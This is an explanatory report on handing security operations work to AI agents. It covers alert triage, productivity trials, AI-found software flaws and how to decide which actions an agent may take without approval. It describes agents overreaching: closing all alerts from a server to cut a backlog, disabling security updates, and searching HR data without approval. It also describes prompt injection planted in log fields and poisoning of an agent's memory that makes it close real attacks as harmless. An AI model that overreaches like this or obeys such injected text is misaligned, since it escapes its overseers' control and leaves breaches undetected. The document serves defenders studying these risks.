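# Delegating security work to AI agents: benefits, under-review and manipulation

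## Security work given to AI agents and the ways it can fail

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. Its analysts spend much of their day on alerts, the warnings that security software raises, and most alerts are caused by harmless activity. Software vendors now sell AI agents that do part of this work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as log searches, code changes or account controls. Microsoft, for example, offers a Security Alert Triage Agent that runs automatically on each new alert of a supported type and can close the alert before anyone has looked at it.

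Organisations give agents other security jobs. Some read or run a program to find flaws an attacker could exploit. In code review, agents check a programmer's proposed change before it goes into the product. In patching, they write fixes for known flaws. In penetration testing, they attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find ways in before an attacker does.

### From log record to containment

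In SQL injection, an old and common attack on websites, an attacker sends a company's public web server a request containing a fragment of database code. If the site passes the fragment on unchecked, the database runs it as a command, and the attacker can copy or change records. The server logs the request like any other, with the time, the sender's network address, the page address, and a line of text identifying the visitor's browser. Such logs and event records are called telemetry once security tools collect them. The sender can write anything in the page address and the browser line.

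The log line goes to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM gathers logs from across the network and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity. It can only check the logs it receives. In the guidance's example, an organisation forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, so no rule will fire for activity on the other two.

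In the example, a detection rule matches the database code and the SIEM raises an alert. Rules also match a lot of harmless activity, because their writers would rather flag too much than miss an attack. The resulting alerts are called false alarms, or false positives. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded telemetry through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 1,022 were harmless, and 433 recorded only a successful login to a mail server. The share of harmless alerts can be much higher in a working SOC. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

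The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert shows a real attack, then closing it or passing it on. In most SOCs, the most junior analysts, known as tier 1, do this work. Passing on a false alarm wastes a colleague's time, while closing the alert on a real attack is a miss, or false negative. The miss rate is the share of real attacks whose alerts are closed at this step.

An agent can now do this whole step. It reads the alert, then queries the SIEM to check, for example, whether the same address sent other requests in the past hour, or whether the server returned far more data than usual or started a program it does not normally run. In one common design, the model uses each result to choose the next search until it reaches a verdict. A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also looks up how important the affected machine is and whether threat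 intelligence (shared information about known attackers, their addresses and their files) bears on the alert. The survey tested the prototype on six invented alerts, so it illustrates the workflow but provides little evidence of how well agents perform. In Microsoft's product, the agent assigns the alert to itself and writes out its reasons. It marks and resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the attack real.

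More senior analysts, at tier 2 and tier 3, investigate the remaining alerts to work out how the attacker got in and which machines and accounts are affected. Agents can help by running the same log searches and by using endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on individual computers and records what their programs do. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a setup, not fully autonomous, in which several coordinated language models query logs for this purpose. The paper's motivation is that overwhelmed analysts often get to only a limited number of their alerts.

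The last step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. In the example, somebody takes the web server off the network, blocks the attacker's address and revokes any passwords the database held. Microsoft leaves this to an analyst. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) reports that in other organisations an analyst can type a request to quarantine a machine and let the agent carry it out.

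### Agents and fixed playbooks

Security teams automated responses long before language models existed. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs playbooks, lists of actions that people wrote in advance for particular events. If a rule detects a known attack tool on a laptop, the playbook quarantines the laptop. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and disrupt a service by isolating it. But an engineer can predict what a playbook will do by reading it.

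That is much harder with an agent, which receives a goal and chooses its own steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly by six agencies in five countries, recommends agents only for low-risk tasks and notes that an agent may act differently on two occasions even when the prompts look identical. This flexibility is also what makes agents attractive. When an employee logs in from an unusual country, for example, an agent with access to the right records can check whether the employee is travelling. Older systems for scoring and grouping alerts follow a fixed analysis and do not fetch more evidence when what they have is inconclusive, as Tsegai and colleagues observe. Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent* draws the same contrast with "static rules or predefined inputs".

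Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because they read a log field as language, whereas a playbook only checks whether it matches a pattern. Prompt injection is text placed in data an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction or as trusted comment. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve it. He argues that SQL injection can be properly fixed, since programmers can make a database handle a visitor's text strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including both instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

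### Four ways to close a real attack as harmless

In the web server example, the injection worked and the attacker is copying customer records, but the agent has closed the alert as harmless. The alert's entry in the queue may look the same whichever of the following failures led the agent to close it.

An agent may simply be wrong. For example, it might search for further activity from an attacker's address after the attacker has moved to a different one, and take the empty result as a sign that nothing happened. Tsegai and colleagues often saw agents dismiss real attacks after searches that returned no records. In such a case the agent has made an error of judgment, as a tired analyst might, without anyone tampering with anything and while doing the job of closing alerts that it was given.

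A manipulated agent is an unaltered agent steered by hostile input. In this version, the attacker left a note in the browser line of the same request, posing as the SOC's administrator and claiming that the entry is on an approved list. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) study such notes in *Poisoning the Watchtower* and point out that even a model with no power to act can do damage this way, because a wrong label delays containment.

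An agent is corrupted if someone has altered or taken over its model, instructions, memory, tools or credentials. Microsoft's agent keeps a memory of "lessons" that analysts teach it about reported emails, and authorised staff can review and reject these lessons. If an agent had a similar memory for web alerts, an intruder could use a stolen analyst account to save a false lesson that database code in requests to this server comes from the company's own testing software. The agent would then close this alert and every later one like it. Someone who stole the agent's credentials could close the alert in the agent's name without using the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in audit logs.

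An agent overreaches when it pursues its assigned task through actions nobody authorised, without an attacker's help. If the managers told the agent to reduce the backlog, it might write a rule that closes every alert from the web server, although its job was to judge alerts and nobody had approved changes to the rules. The joint guidance describes a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. Patel describes a financial firm whose SOC agent searched HR and payroll data without approval during a phishing investigation. He names neither the firm nor a source, so his account illustrates overreach but is not evidence of how often it happens.

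NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, draws similar lines for agents of every sort. NIST separates the risk of hostile data, the risk of insecure models such as those with poisoned training data, and the risk of harmful actions that occur without hostile input. In practice one failure can lead to another. If the note in the log gets the agent to save a false lesson, a manipulation has left a corrupted agent behind. The next clean alert tells them apart, because an agent that was only manipulated will handle it normally. The distinction matters to whoever has to clean up:

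| Failure | Where the evidence lies | What keeps it from recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | In logs the agent never searched | Better search procedures, tested on known attacks |
| Manipulated | In the text of the alert or log itself | Limits on what outsiders' text can make the agent do |
| Corrupted | In changes to its memory, instructions or tools, or in strange use of its credentials | A clean copy of the agent and new credentials |
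| Overreaching | In the record of the agent's actions, beyond its assigned task | Removal of the permission it misused |

### How under-review hides the failure

In all four cases, an analyst could catch the theft by reopening the alert and checking the database server's outgoing traffic, without knowing which failure led the agent to close it. Under-review, which means checking delegated work less than its risk requires, lets a breach go unnoticed after the agent wrongly closes an alert. The normal workflow encourages this. A person reviews the alerts that the agent passes on and soon finds out if it was too cautious, but a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues note. A team can therefore spend its whole day checking the agent's work and never see an attack that it missed.

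Opening the closed alert may not be enough to catch the error either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, and Patel warns that analysts may stop questioning an agent that sounds authoritative. The agent's written explanation can make this worse because it may repeat the original error fluently. In the manipulated case, it might accurately report that the entry is described as approved in the log. A reviewer who reads only the explanation can confirm that it matches the agent's decision, but this doesn't show that the decision was correct.

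### Why security is harder to delegate than other work

An agent that books travel or answers customers can fail in the same four ways, but most of what it reads comes from people who want it to succeed. To inject a prompt, an attacker has to get it into a document or web page that the agent will later open. In a SOC, attackers routinely write part of the input because the SOC logs hostile traffic by design. Pandey and Bhujang list URLs, user-agent strings, email headers, domain names and attempted usernames among the fields an outsider can fill. The request that carries the attack can therefore also carry text telling the agent that the request is harmless. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) adds a less direct route, in which the attacker submits a poisoned description to a public threat-intelligence feed and the SOC's own systems fetch it when they look up an address. That paper describes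 the routes but doesn't measure how often they work, because it assumes the attacker can write whatever the injection needs.

An agent's missed attacks are also harder to notice than its false alarms. When it wrongly blocks an employee's account, the employee rings the help desk, but when it wrongly closes an alert, only the intruder knows. At one real attack per ten thousand alerts, an agent that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time and would leave an empty queue. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, gives some idea of how long intrusions go unnoticed. In those cases, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before detection. Organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, an outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in 14%. These figures cover all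 kinds of intrusion, whether or not an AI agent had a part in the defence, and they leave out undiscovered break-ins.

Security agents need access that others could misuse. An agent cannot judge a suspicious email without reading it, and cannot contain an attack without the power to disconnect machines or disable accounts. Even Microsoft's triage agent, whose listed permissions are mostly for reading, needs the right to manage alerts, which lets it close them. An agent with such access can become a confused deputy, a trusted program with high privileges that a less privileged party gets to act on its behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a "nearly true story" about a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage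 statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output. When one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. It had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to keep the two apart. Hardy says the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission.

Hardy proposed giving the program a separate token of authority for each file, so that a user's request could never draw on the company's permission. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no equivalent repair exists inside the model, and he advises limiting what the surrounding system can do. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This is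 workable for an assistant that sorts email from strangers. But a triage agent reads text from attackers all day, and attackers have no privileges in the SOC, so under a literal reading of the rule the agent could not close an alert.

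## Estimating what an agent will gain

Governments have begun to describe what organisations might gain by taking on these risks. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) is guidance that the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released jointly in August 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* lists four expected benefits: better ranking of risks, better detection of threats and flaws, faster response and recovery, and less repetitive manual work.

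The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) explains how this might happen in a SOC in a longer text published in May. AI could assemble alerts and logs into one account of an incident, spare analysts manual searches, and run several playbooks at once when incidents coincide. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK AI Security Institute expects gains in much the same areas, including hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Both texts describe expected gains, and the Australian one illustrates them with an invented SOC. Buyers who want measurements have to rely on trials, most of which vendors ran or supported.

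### Less time per alert

An agent saves analysts time by running searches and writing up the results before they open an alert. An SC Media article about Google's security agents reports a saving of 29 minutes out of 30 but doesn't explain how it was measured. Savings are smaller in trials with a comparison group.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran one such trial with Dropzone AI, a company that sells an agent for investigating alerts. The organisers randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the agent, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about a cloud storage folder open to the public and one about failed logins. According to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), the group with the agent was 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. It was also right more often about whether the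 case needed further action (97% versus 68% on the storage alert, and 85% versus 63% on the login alert). The Alliance advertises this as "22–29% more accurate", but those figures are percentage points, and the relative improvement is 35% to 43%.

Dropzone AI supported the project, but the Alliance says the company had no influence on the findings. A bigger limitation is that the trial tested many people on only two alerts. If the agent handled both well, the results cannot show how analysts respond when an agent is wrong.

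*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) gives early figures from working SOCs. It compares 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents and drafts log searches on request, with 88 similar organisations that had not. Across 95,522 incidents, adopters showed no significant difference in the first two months but resolved incidents about 30% faster in the third, a result that was barely statistically significant. Bono, Grana and Xu, who all work at Microsoft, warn that an organisation may have bought Copilot in the same budget round that paid for more analysts.

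Microsoft has since run randomised trials, which avoid that problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes giving some of 162 administrators an agent that helps manage the rules for who may sign in and how. Those with the agent took 43% less time and were 48% more accurate than those without it. These results are for identity administration, and results for alerts may differ.

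Another Microsoft trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), shows where the saved time comes from. It tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 outside security analysts received a queue of 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent, with the emails in random order. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front. The third received the same order but did not know that an agent had produced it.

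Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. This figure assumes the workflow that Microsoft sells, in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless without an analyst reading it. In the trial, analysts read the whole queue, so Bono calculated the result afterwards by combining their work on the emails at the front with the agent's verdicts on the rest. He attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only about 12% of the emails in his collection were malicious, so an analyst who sees only those has about an eighth as many to read.

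The 6.5-fold gain also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Microsoft's agent made none on this collection, but the collection held only 93 emails, 11 of them malicious. Bono therefore planted some false verdicts and recalculated the gain for an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right 80% of the time when it labels an email malicious. If a fifth of the emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1-fold. Analysts working with this agent would then catch 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for unaided analysts, although that difference could be due to chance.

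When analysts read everything, the gain almost vanished. The group with the agent needed 50.5 minutes for the queue and the unaided group 56.9, a saving of 11% that was well within the range of chance. (The paper's table labels these figures as seconds per email, but they agree with its other timings only as minutes for all 25 emails.)

### Subtracting the time spent checking

A SOC can use these timings to work out how much of the gain survives its own checks:

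*Net saving = hours without the agent − hours on emails it passes on − hours rechecking emails it closes − hours of upkeep.*

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails a week, of which 120 are malicious. Bono's unaided analysts spent 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one, so reading them all would take 39 hours. If an agent sorts the emails without error, it closes the 880 harmless ones and passes on the other 120. Analysts with the agent spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, or 5.6 hours for all 120. The SOC therefore saves 33.4 hours a week, before subtracting any time spent checking the agent's decisions.

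Some of the 880 closed emails need a second look, because otherwise nobody would notice if the agent began to make mistakes. Analysts who could see the agent's verdict spent 1.8 minutes on a harmless email. Someone also has to correct the agent's lessons, adjust its settings and look into its errors. The table assumes this upkeep takes seven hours a week, an invented figure that each SOC should replace with its own.

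| Closed emails rechecked | Hours of rechecking | Hours saved before upkeep | Hours saved after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.4 | 26.4 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 30.8 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 13.2 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| All, at 1.8 minutes each | 26.4 | 7.0 | 0 |
| All, at 2.4 minutes each | 35.2 | −1.8 | −8.8 |

If analysts recheck every closed email at the trial's pace, the agent saves seven hours, but upkeep takes all of them. If they spend 2.4 minutes on each, as they would have without an agent, the SOC loses time even before upkeep. The break-even point is just under 2.3 minutes per closed email, so a full recheck saves time only if it is faster than the original job.

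Analysts may also check less accurately when they check faster. Bono planted a malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict in each queue. Analysts who saw the verdict missed this email 46% of the time, while unaided analysts missed such emails 17% of the time. He concludes that analysts should not read emails the agent has closed, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. That advice is safe only if the agent closes very few malicious emails, which a SOC has to verify for itself before following it.

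The estimated gain also depends on the share of emails that are malicious. At 30%, Bono's estimate drops to between 2.0 and 2.6 times, because the agent can take fewer emails out of the queue. An organisation whose mail filter already removes most of the harmless reports should expect less than the headline figure.

### More alerts examined, at all hours

The example assumes that the team used to read every email, but many teams don't review all their alerts. Bono, Grana and Xu cite a 2023 estimate from Vectra AI, a security vendor, that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. Even a mediocre agent is an improvement for alerts that nobody would have opened, because the SOC would otherwise have missed any attacks it catches. The agent increases the share of alerts that get reviewed, but it may not reduce the team's hours.

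An agent may even add to a team's work. Suppose it goes through 10,000 neglected alerts and passes 5% of them to an analyst who needs 20 minutes for each. The analyst then has 167 hours of new work. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC where about one alert in 10,000 was a real attack. At that rate, the analyst would find one attack at best. Finding it can be worth a month of an analyst's time, but the SOC needs to have that time available. Before extending an agent to neglected alerts, a team should run it on a sample and count how many alerts it passes to analysts.

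Agents can also work at night and at weekends, when many SOCs have few people on duty. None of these trials measured that benefit. The closest evidence is the Cloud Security Alliance's finding on fatigue. The researchers scored each investigation against seven expected steps, and the unaided group's score fell by 29% from the first alert to the second, against 16% for the group with the agent. But two alerts are much less work than a night shift, and the second may have been harder than the first. An alert that the agent passes on overnight also waits until morning unless the SOC has an analyst on call or lets the agent respond by itself.

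### Faster containment

An agent does not shorten every step between an alert and containment. Suppose an alert waits four hours in the queue, an analyst investigates for 30 minutes, a manager takes an hour to approve disconnecting the server, and the disconnection takes five minutes. An agent then cuts the investigation to one minute, as in SC Media's account of Google's product. If an analyst has to start the agent, the SOC saves 29 minutes out of more than five and a half hours. If the agent starts when the alert arrives, the SOC saves almost four and a half hours, and nearly all the remaining time is the wait for approval. The Australian guidance expects agents to run playbooks "at machine speed" but keeps people in charge of high-impact decisions, so that wait would remain for the most serious actions.

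Microsoft's 2024 study of working SOCs is sometimes the closest thing to evidence on how quickly a SOC stops serious intrusions, but it measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when someone marked it as resolved. This leaves out time in the queue and includes false alarms, which are also marked as resolved. The study also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours. A 30% shorter time to resolve may therefore be compatible with no change in how quickly a SOC stops serious intrusions.

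Faster work plausibly reduces damage, because an intruder with less time can usually steal less. Cyber Daily quotes a June 2026 statement by the Five Eyes agencies (those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) that organisations using AI in their security operations reduce "both the cost and impact of incidents". But the trials above measured minutes and correct verdicts, not breaches, stolen records or losses. Serious breaches are also so rare in any one SOC that comparing the year before adopting agents with the year after would reveal little.

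Independent field evidence is scarce too. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, going back to 2015, and found that only a few came from working SOCs. They class a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot as vendor or preprint evidence, a step below peer-reviewed field trials with analysts. A buyer can partly make up for the missing evidence by timing its own incidents, from first alert to containment, for some months before deploying the agent.

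### Flaws reported, confirmed and fixed

There is more evidence on finding flaws in software, and some of it is impressive. An agent can read a whole program, follow user input through it, and write a test that shows whether the input does harm. According to the Australian guidance, this should catch logic errors that scanners looking for known patterns miss.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested how well automated systems find and fix software flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted and wrote patches without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. In a contest, though, the organisers know where most of the flaws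 are and can score a patch immediately.

Outside a contest, somebody has to confirm each finding and persuade the people who maintain the software to fix it. The largest public record of this process comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, its most capable family of models for security work. Anthropic also searches open-source software with its models and reports flaws to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this open-source work, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines each one:

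| Stage | Total at 2 November 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including duplicates and ones the maintainers won't fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after review and 3,225 sent directly without that check |
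| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix |

Of the findings reviewed, 94.2% were confirmed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, so the percentage does not describe the other 31,590. A confirmed flaw may also be trivial in practice, for example because it lies in code the program rarely runs.

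VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2%. But both sets of figures may be right, because the 94.2% covers only reviewed findings, while Anthropic's scanner sends reports without outside review to projects that ask for them. The curl figures come from one project, but they give some idea of how much checking recipients of unreviewed findings have to do. Cornelißen describes an earlier case in which curl's Daniel Stenberg spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity flaw.

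Critics and Anthropic also disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck counts 217, a number repeated in the news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen found that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The higher number is the better measure of repair, although it is Anthropic's own. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

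VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the flaws are unimportant, because the aim of finding them is to fix them before attackers use them.

Other programmes disclose less. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, with no matching figure for fixes. IBM and Red Hat say they have found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in Java libraries, the ready-made components programmers use to build software. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), the companies named no libraries and gave no severity ratings, catalogue numbers or dates, so outsiders cannot check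 the claim.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the British Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives evidence from a user of the models rather than a seller. It describes a pilot in which teams from nine public bodies spent a month using commercial models to search the government's public code. They made 407 findings, some already covered by other safeguards. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding the cost of the staff who built the tools and checked the results. The pilot shows that the method can work cheaply, but not how much it adds, because the centre gives no total for fixes below the critical level and made no comparison with human testers.

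### Why repair can remain the bottleneck

In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 (Openwall, 2026). By November, the share with a known patch had risen from about 6% to about 12%, but the number without one had also risen, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports were only days old, which left little time for a patch. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November totals, so the comparison with May is rough.

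Human capacity limits the gain at several steps. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. In the UK pilot, agents produced candidate flaws far faster than people could validate them. A maintainer then has to understand each validated flaw, write or approve a fix, and make sure the fix breaks nothing else.

A patch protects users only once they install it. According to SC Media, Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covered 13,000 organisations, found that the median time to fully resolve a known vulnerability was 43 days. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a list kept by CISA, the US cyber security agency. They already knew about these flaws, so an agent that only finds more flaws would not have helped. Fixes can be delayed because some programs are too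 fragile or too important to interrupt, and others belong to a supplier that has to act first.

When software makers fix flaws faster, their customers can even face a longer queue of patches to install. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. The patches improve the product, but each customer still has to test and install the release. IBM and Red Hat's programme helps with this step by rewriting fixes for the older library versions that companies still run, so customers don't have to upgrade.

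If a team can fix 40 flaws a month and an agent raises the number of confirmed flaws from 50 to 200 a month, the team still fixes 40, and its backlog grows by 160 a month instead of 10. The team is safer only if the agent helps it choose more dangerous flaws to fix than before, which requires good severity ratings. In an analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, too many to help a team decide where to start, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

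An agent that writes patches could raise the limit of 40 if the patches are correct and someone has time to review them. Before buying a tool that finds flaws, a team should count how many flaws it fixes each month and how many confirmed ones are waiting to be fixed. If the backlog is long, the team will gain more from help with ranking, testing and installing fixes than from finding more flaws.

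## Choosing what the agent may do without approval

In the containment example, the server stayed connected for an hour after the agent's investigation, until a manager approved taking it off the network. If the agent could disconnect servers without approval, the attacker would not have that extra hour, but the agent might also disconnect a healthy server that takes customer orders.

A SOC has to weigh this for each kind of action, because the same agent may be safe with one and dangerous with another. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to deciding how much authority to give security agents, gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. The SOC could let the agent search freely and require approval for deletions. The SOC could also have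 the agent move messages to a quarantine folder instead of deleting them, since a move is easy to reverse.

### Rating an action

Someone who knows the organisation's systems can rate an action in five steps:

1. Define the action and its permitted targets. "Isolate an employee's laptop" is narrow enough to rate, while "contain threats" is not.
2. Estimate the harm if the agent is wrong, assuming the worst target on the list.
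3. Estimate the reach, counting repeats. An agent that mistakes a new software update for malware may make the same mistake on every laptop within minutes.
4. Work out who could undo the action, how long that would take, and how they would find out that it was wrong.
5. Estimate what an attacker could do before an approver answers. This is the cost of waiting.

A person should approve an action if a mistake could do more damage than the organisation can absorb, or if nobody could undo it in time. When waiting could also do harm, the SOC can put an approver on call to cut the wait from an hour to five minutes.

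For less dangerous actions, the SOC can compare two expected costs. Assuming that an approver would stop every wrong action, acting at once is better on average when:

*chance that the target is compromised × damage avoided by not waiting > chance that it is not compromised × cost of the wrong action.*

Suppose isolating a healthy laptop costs £100 in lost work, and four out of five laptops the agent isolates are infected. Letting the agent act without waiting for approval then saves money if the faster response prevents more than £25 of damage per infected laptop. If a wrong firewall change costs £500,000 in lost business and the agent is right equally often, the faster response would have to prevent more than £125,000 of damage per correct change.

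The chance that the target is compromised can be much lower than an agent's accuracy suggests. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an agent that catches it but misjudges 1% of the harmless alerts would isolate about 100 healthy laptops for each infected one. Acting at once would then have to avoid £10,000 of damage per infected laptop to be worthwhile. A SOC should therefore check what share of the agent's proposed isolations are correct before letting it carry them out.

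### Five common actions

These ratings would suit an ordinary office-based company. A hospital would rate some of them differently, because a "laptop" there may control medical equipment.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reach | Undoing it | Cost of waiting | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Usually low, higher if confidential data leaks | All data the agent can read | Nothing to undo, except that a leak is permanent | Delays every later step | No approval, from listed sources |
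| Closing an alert | Up to a full breach | One alert, or all alerts like it | One click, if anyone notices | Very low | No approval for alert types the SOC has tested |
| Isolating one laptop | Some hours of one person's work | One machine | Minutes | High if malware is spreading | No approval, up to an hourly cap |
| Disabling an administrator's account | Loss of control over important systems | Everything that account runs | Minutes, if another administrator can sign in | Very high | On-call approval |
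| Changing the firewall across the company | Much of the business stops | Every office and many customers | Minutes to days | Varies, high during a fast-spreading attack | Approval, then one site at a time |

Gathering evidence should rarely need approval, since an agent that has to ask before each search saves little time. But some ways of gathering evidence can do harm. If the agent uploads a suspicious contract to a public malware scanner, outsiders may be able to read it. If the agent opens a link from a phishing email, the attacker may learn that someone is investigating. The SOC can avoid both problems by giving the agent a list of internal sources and treating anything that sends data outside as a separate action.

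If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the mistake may in practice be permanent, because nobody is likely to notice it. This risk is easy to underrate, since closing an alert disconnects nobody and an analyst can reopen it with a click. A harmless alert can wait in the queue without damage, so the main benefit of letting an agent close it is to save the analyst time. It is therefore reasonable to let an agent close alerts of a type on which the SOC has measured the agent's miss rate, and to keep alerts about administrators and critical servers for people.

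Isolating one laptop is often a better candidate for automation, even though it looks more drastic. EDR software can cut the laptop's other network connections while keeping its own link to the security team, which can then reverse the isolation remotely. The permission needs a cap, for instance three laptops an hour, after which the agent has to ask for approval. Otherwise an attacker could set off false alarms to make the agent disconnect a whole department. The agent should also take the list of laptops from an inventory it cannot edit, so it cannot isolate a server by mislabelling it as a laptop.

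Both mistakes are serious when the account belongs to an administrator. An intruder who controls one can switch off security tools and create new accounts within minutes. But if the agent disables an honest administrator's account during an attack, it may remove the person best able to stop the attack. A SOC can let the agent end the account's open sessions immediately, which forces whoever is using it to sign in again, while an on-call analyst decides whether to disable the account. This stops an intruder who has only stolen a session, but not one who also has the password and can pass the second login check. The company also needs an emergency account that the agent cannot disable.

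A company-wide firewall change needs a person's approval because few companies know every connection their business depends on. A bad rule can even block the remote access engineers would use to remove it. Engineers can limit the damage by applying the rule at one site first and setting the firewall to restore the old rules after ten minutes unless someone confirms the new ones. Blocking a single outside address is a much smaller action, and the SOC can rate it separately. The agent still needs a list of addresses it may never block, such as the company's payment provider's.

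### The NCSC's framework and its call for proof

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own framework for rating defensive actions in September 2026, in *One does not simply defend agentically* by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The paper starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker mostly needs to know facts such as whether an exploit exists for a given flaw.

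In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument that automated tools work well when success is obvious, as when an exploit works. Defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack may have little consequence for the attacker, but defenders work on live systems, where a patch can take down the VPN that employees use to connect from home. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

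The framework rates an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach and reversibility correspond to the third and fourth steps above, while impact and criticality both relate to the harm a wrong action could do. Predictability is a useful addition because two actions with the same worst-case harm may differ in how well an engineer can foresee their results. The five criteria don't cover the harm that waiting could cause, so a SOC has to estimate that separately before deciding whether a risk is worth taking.

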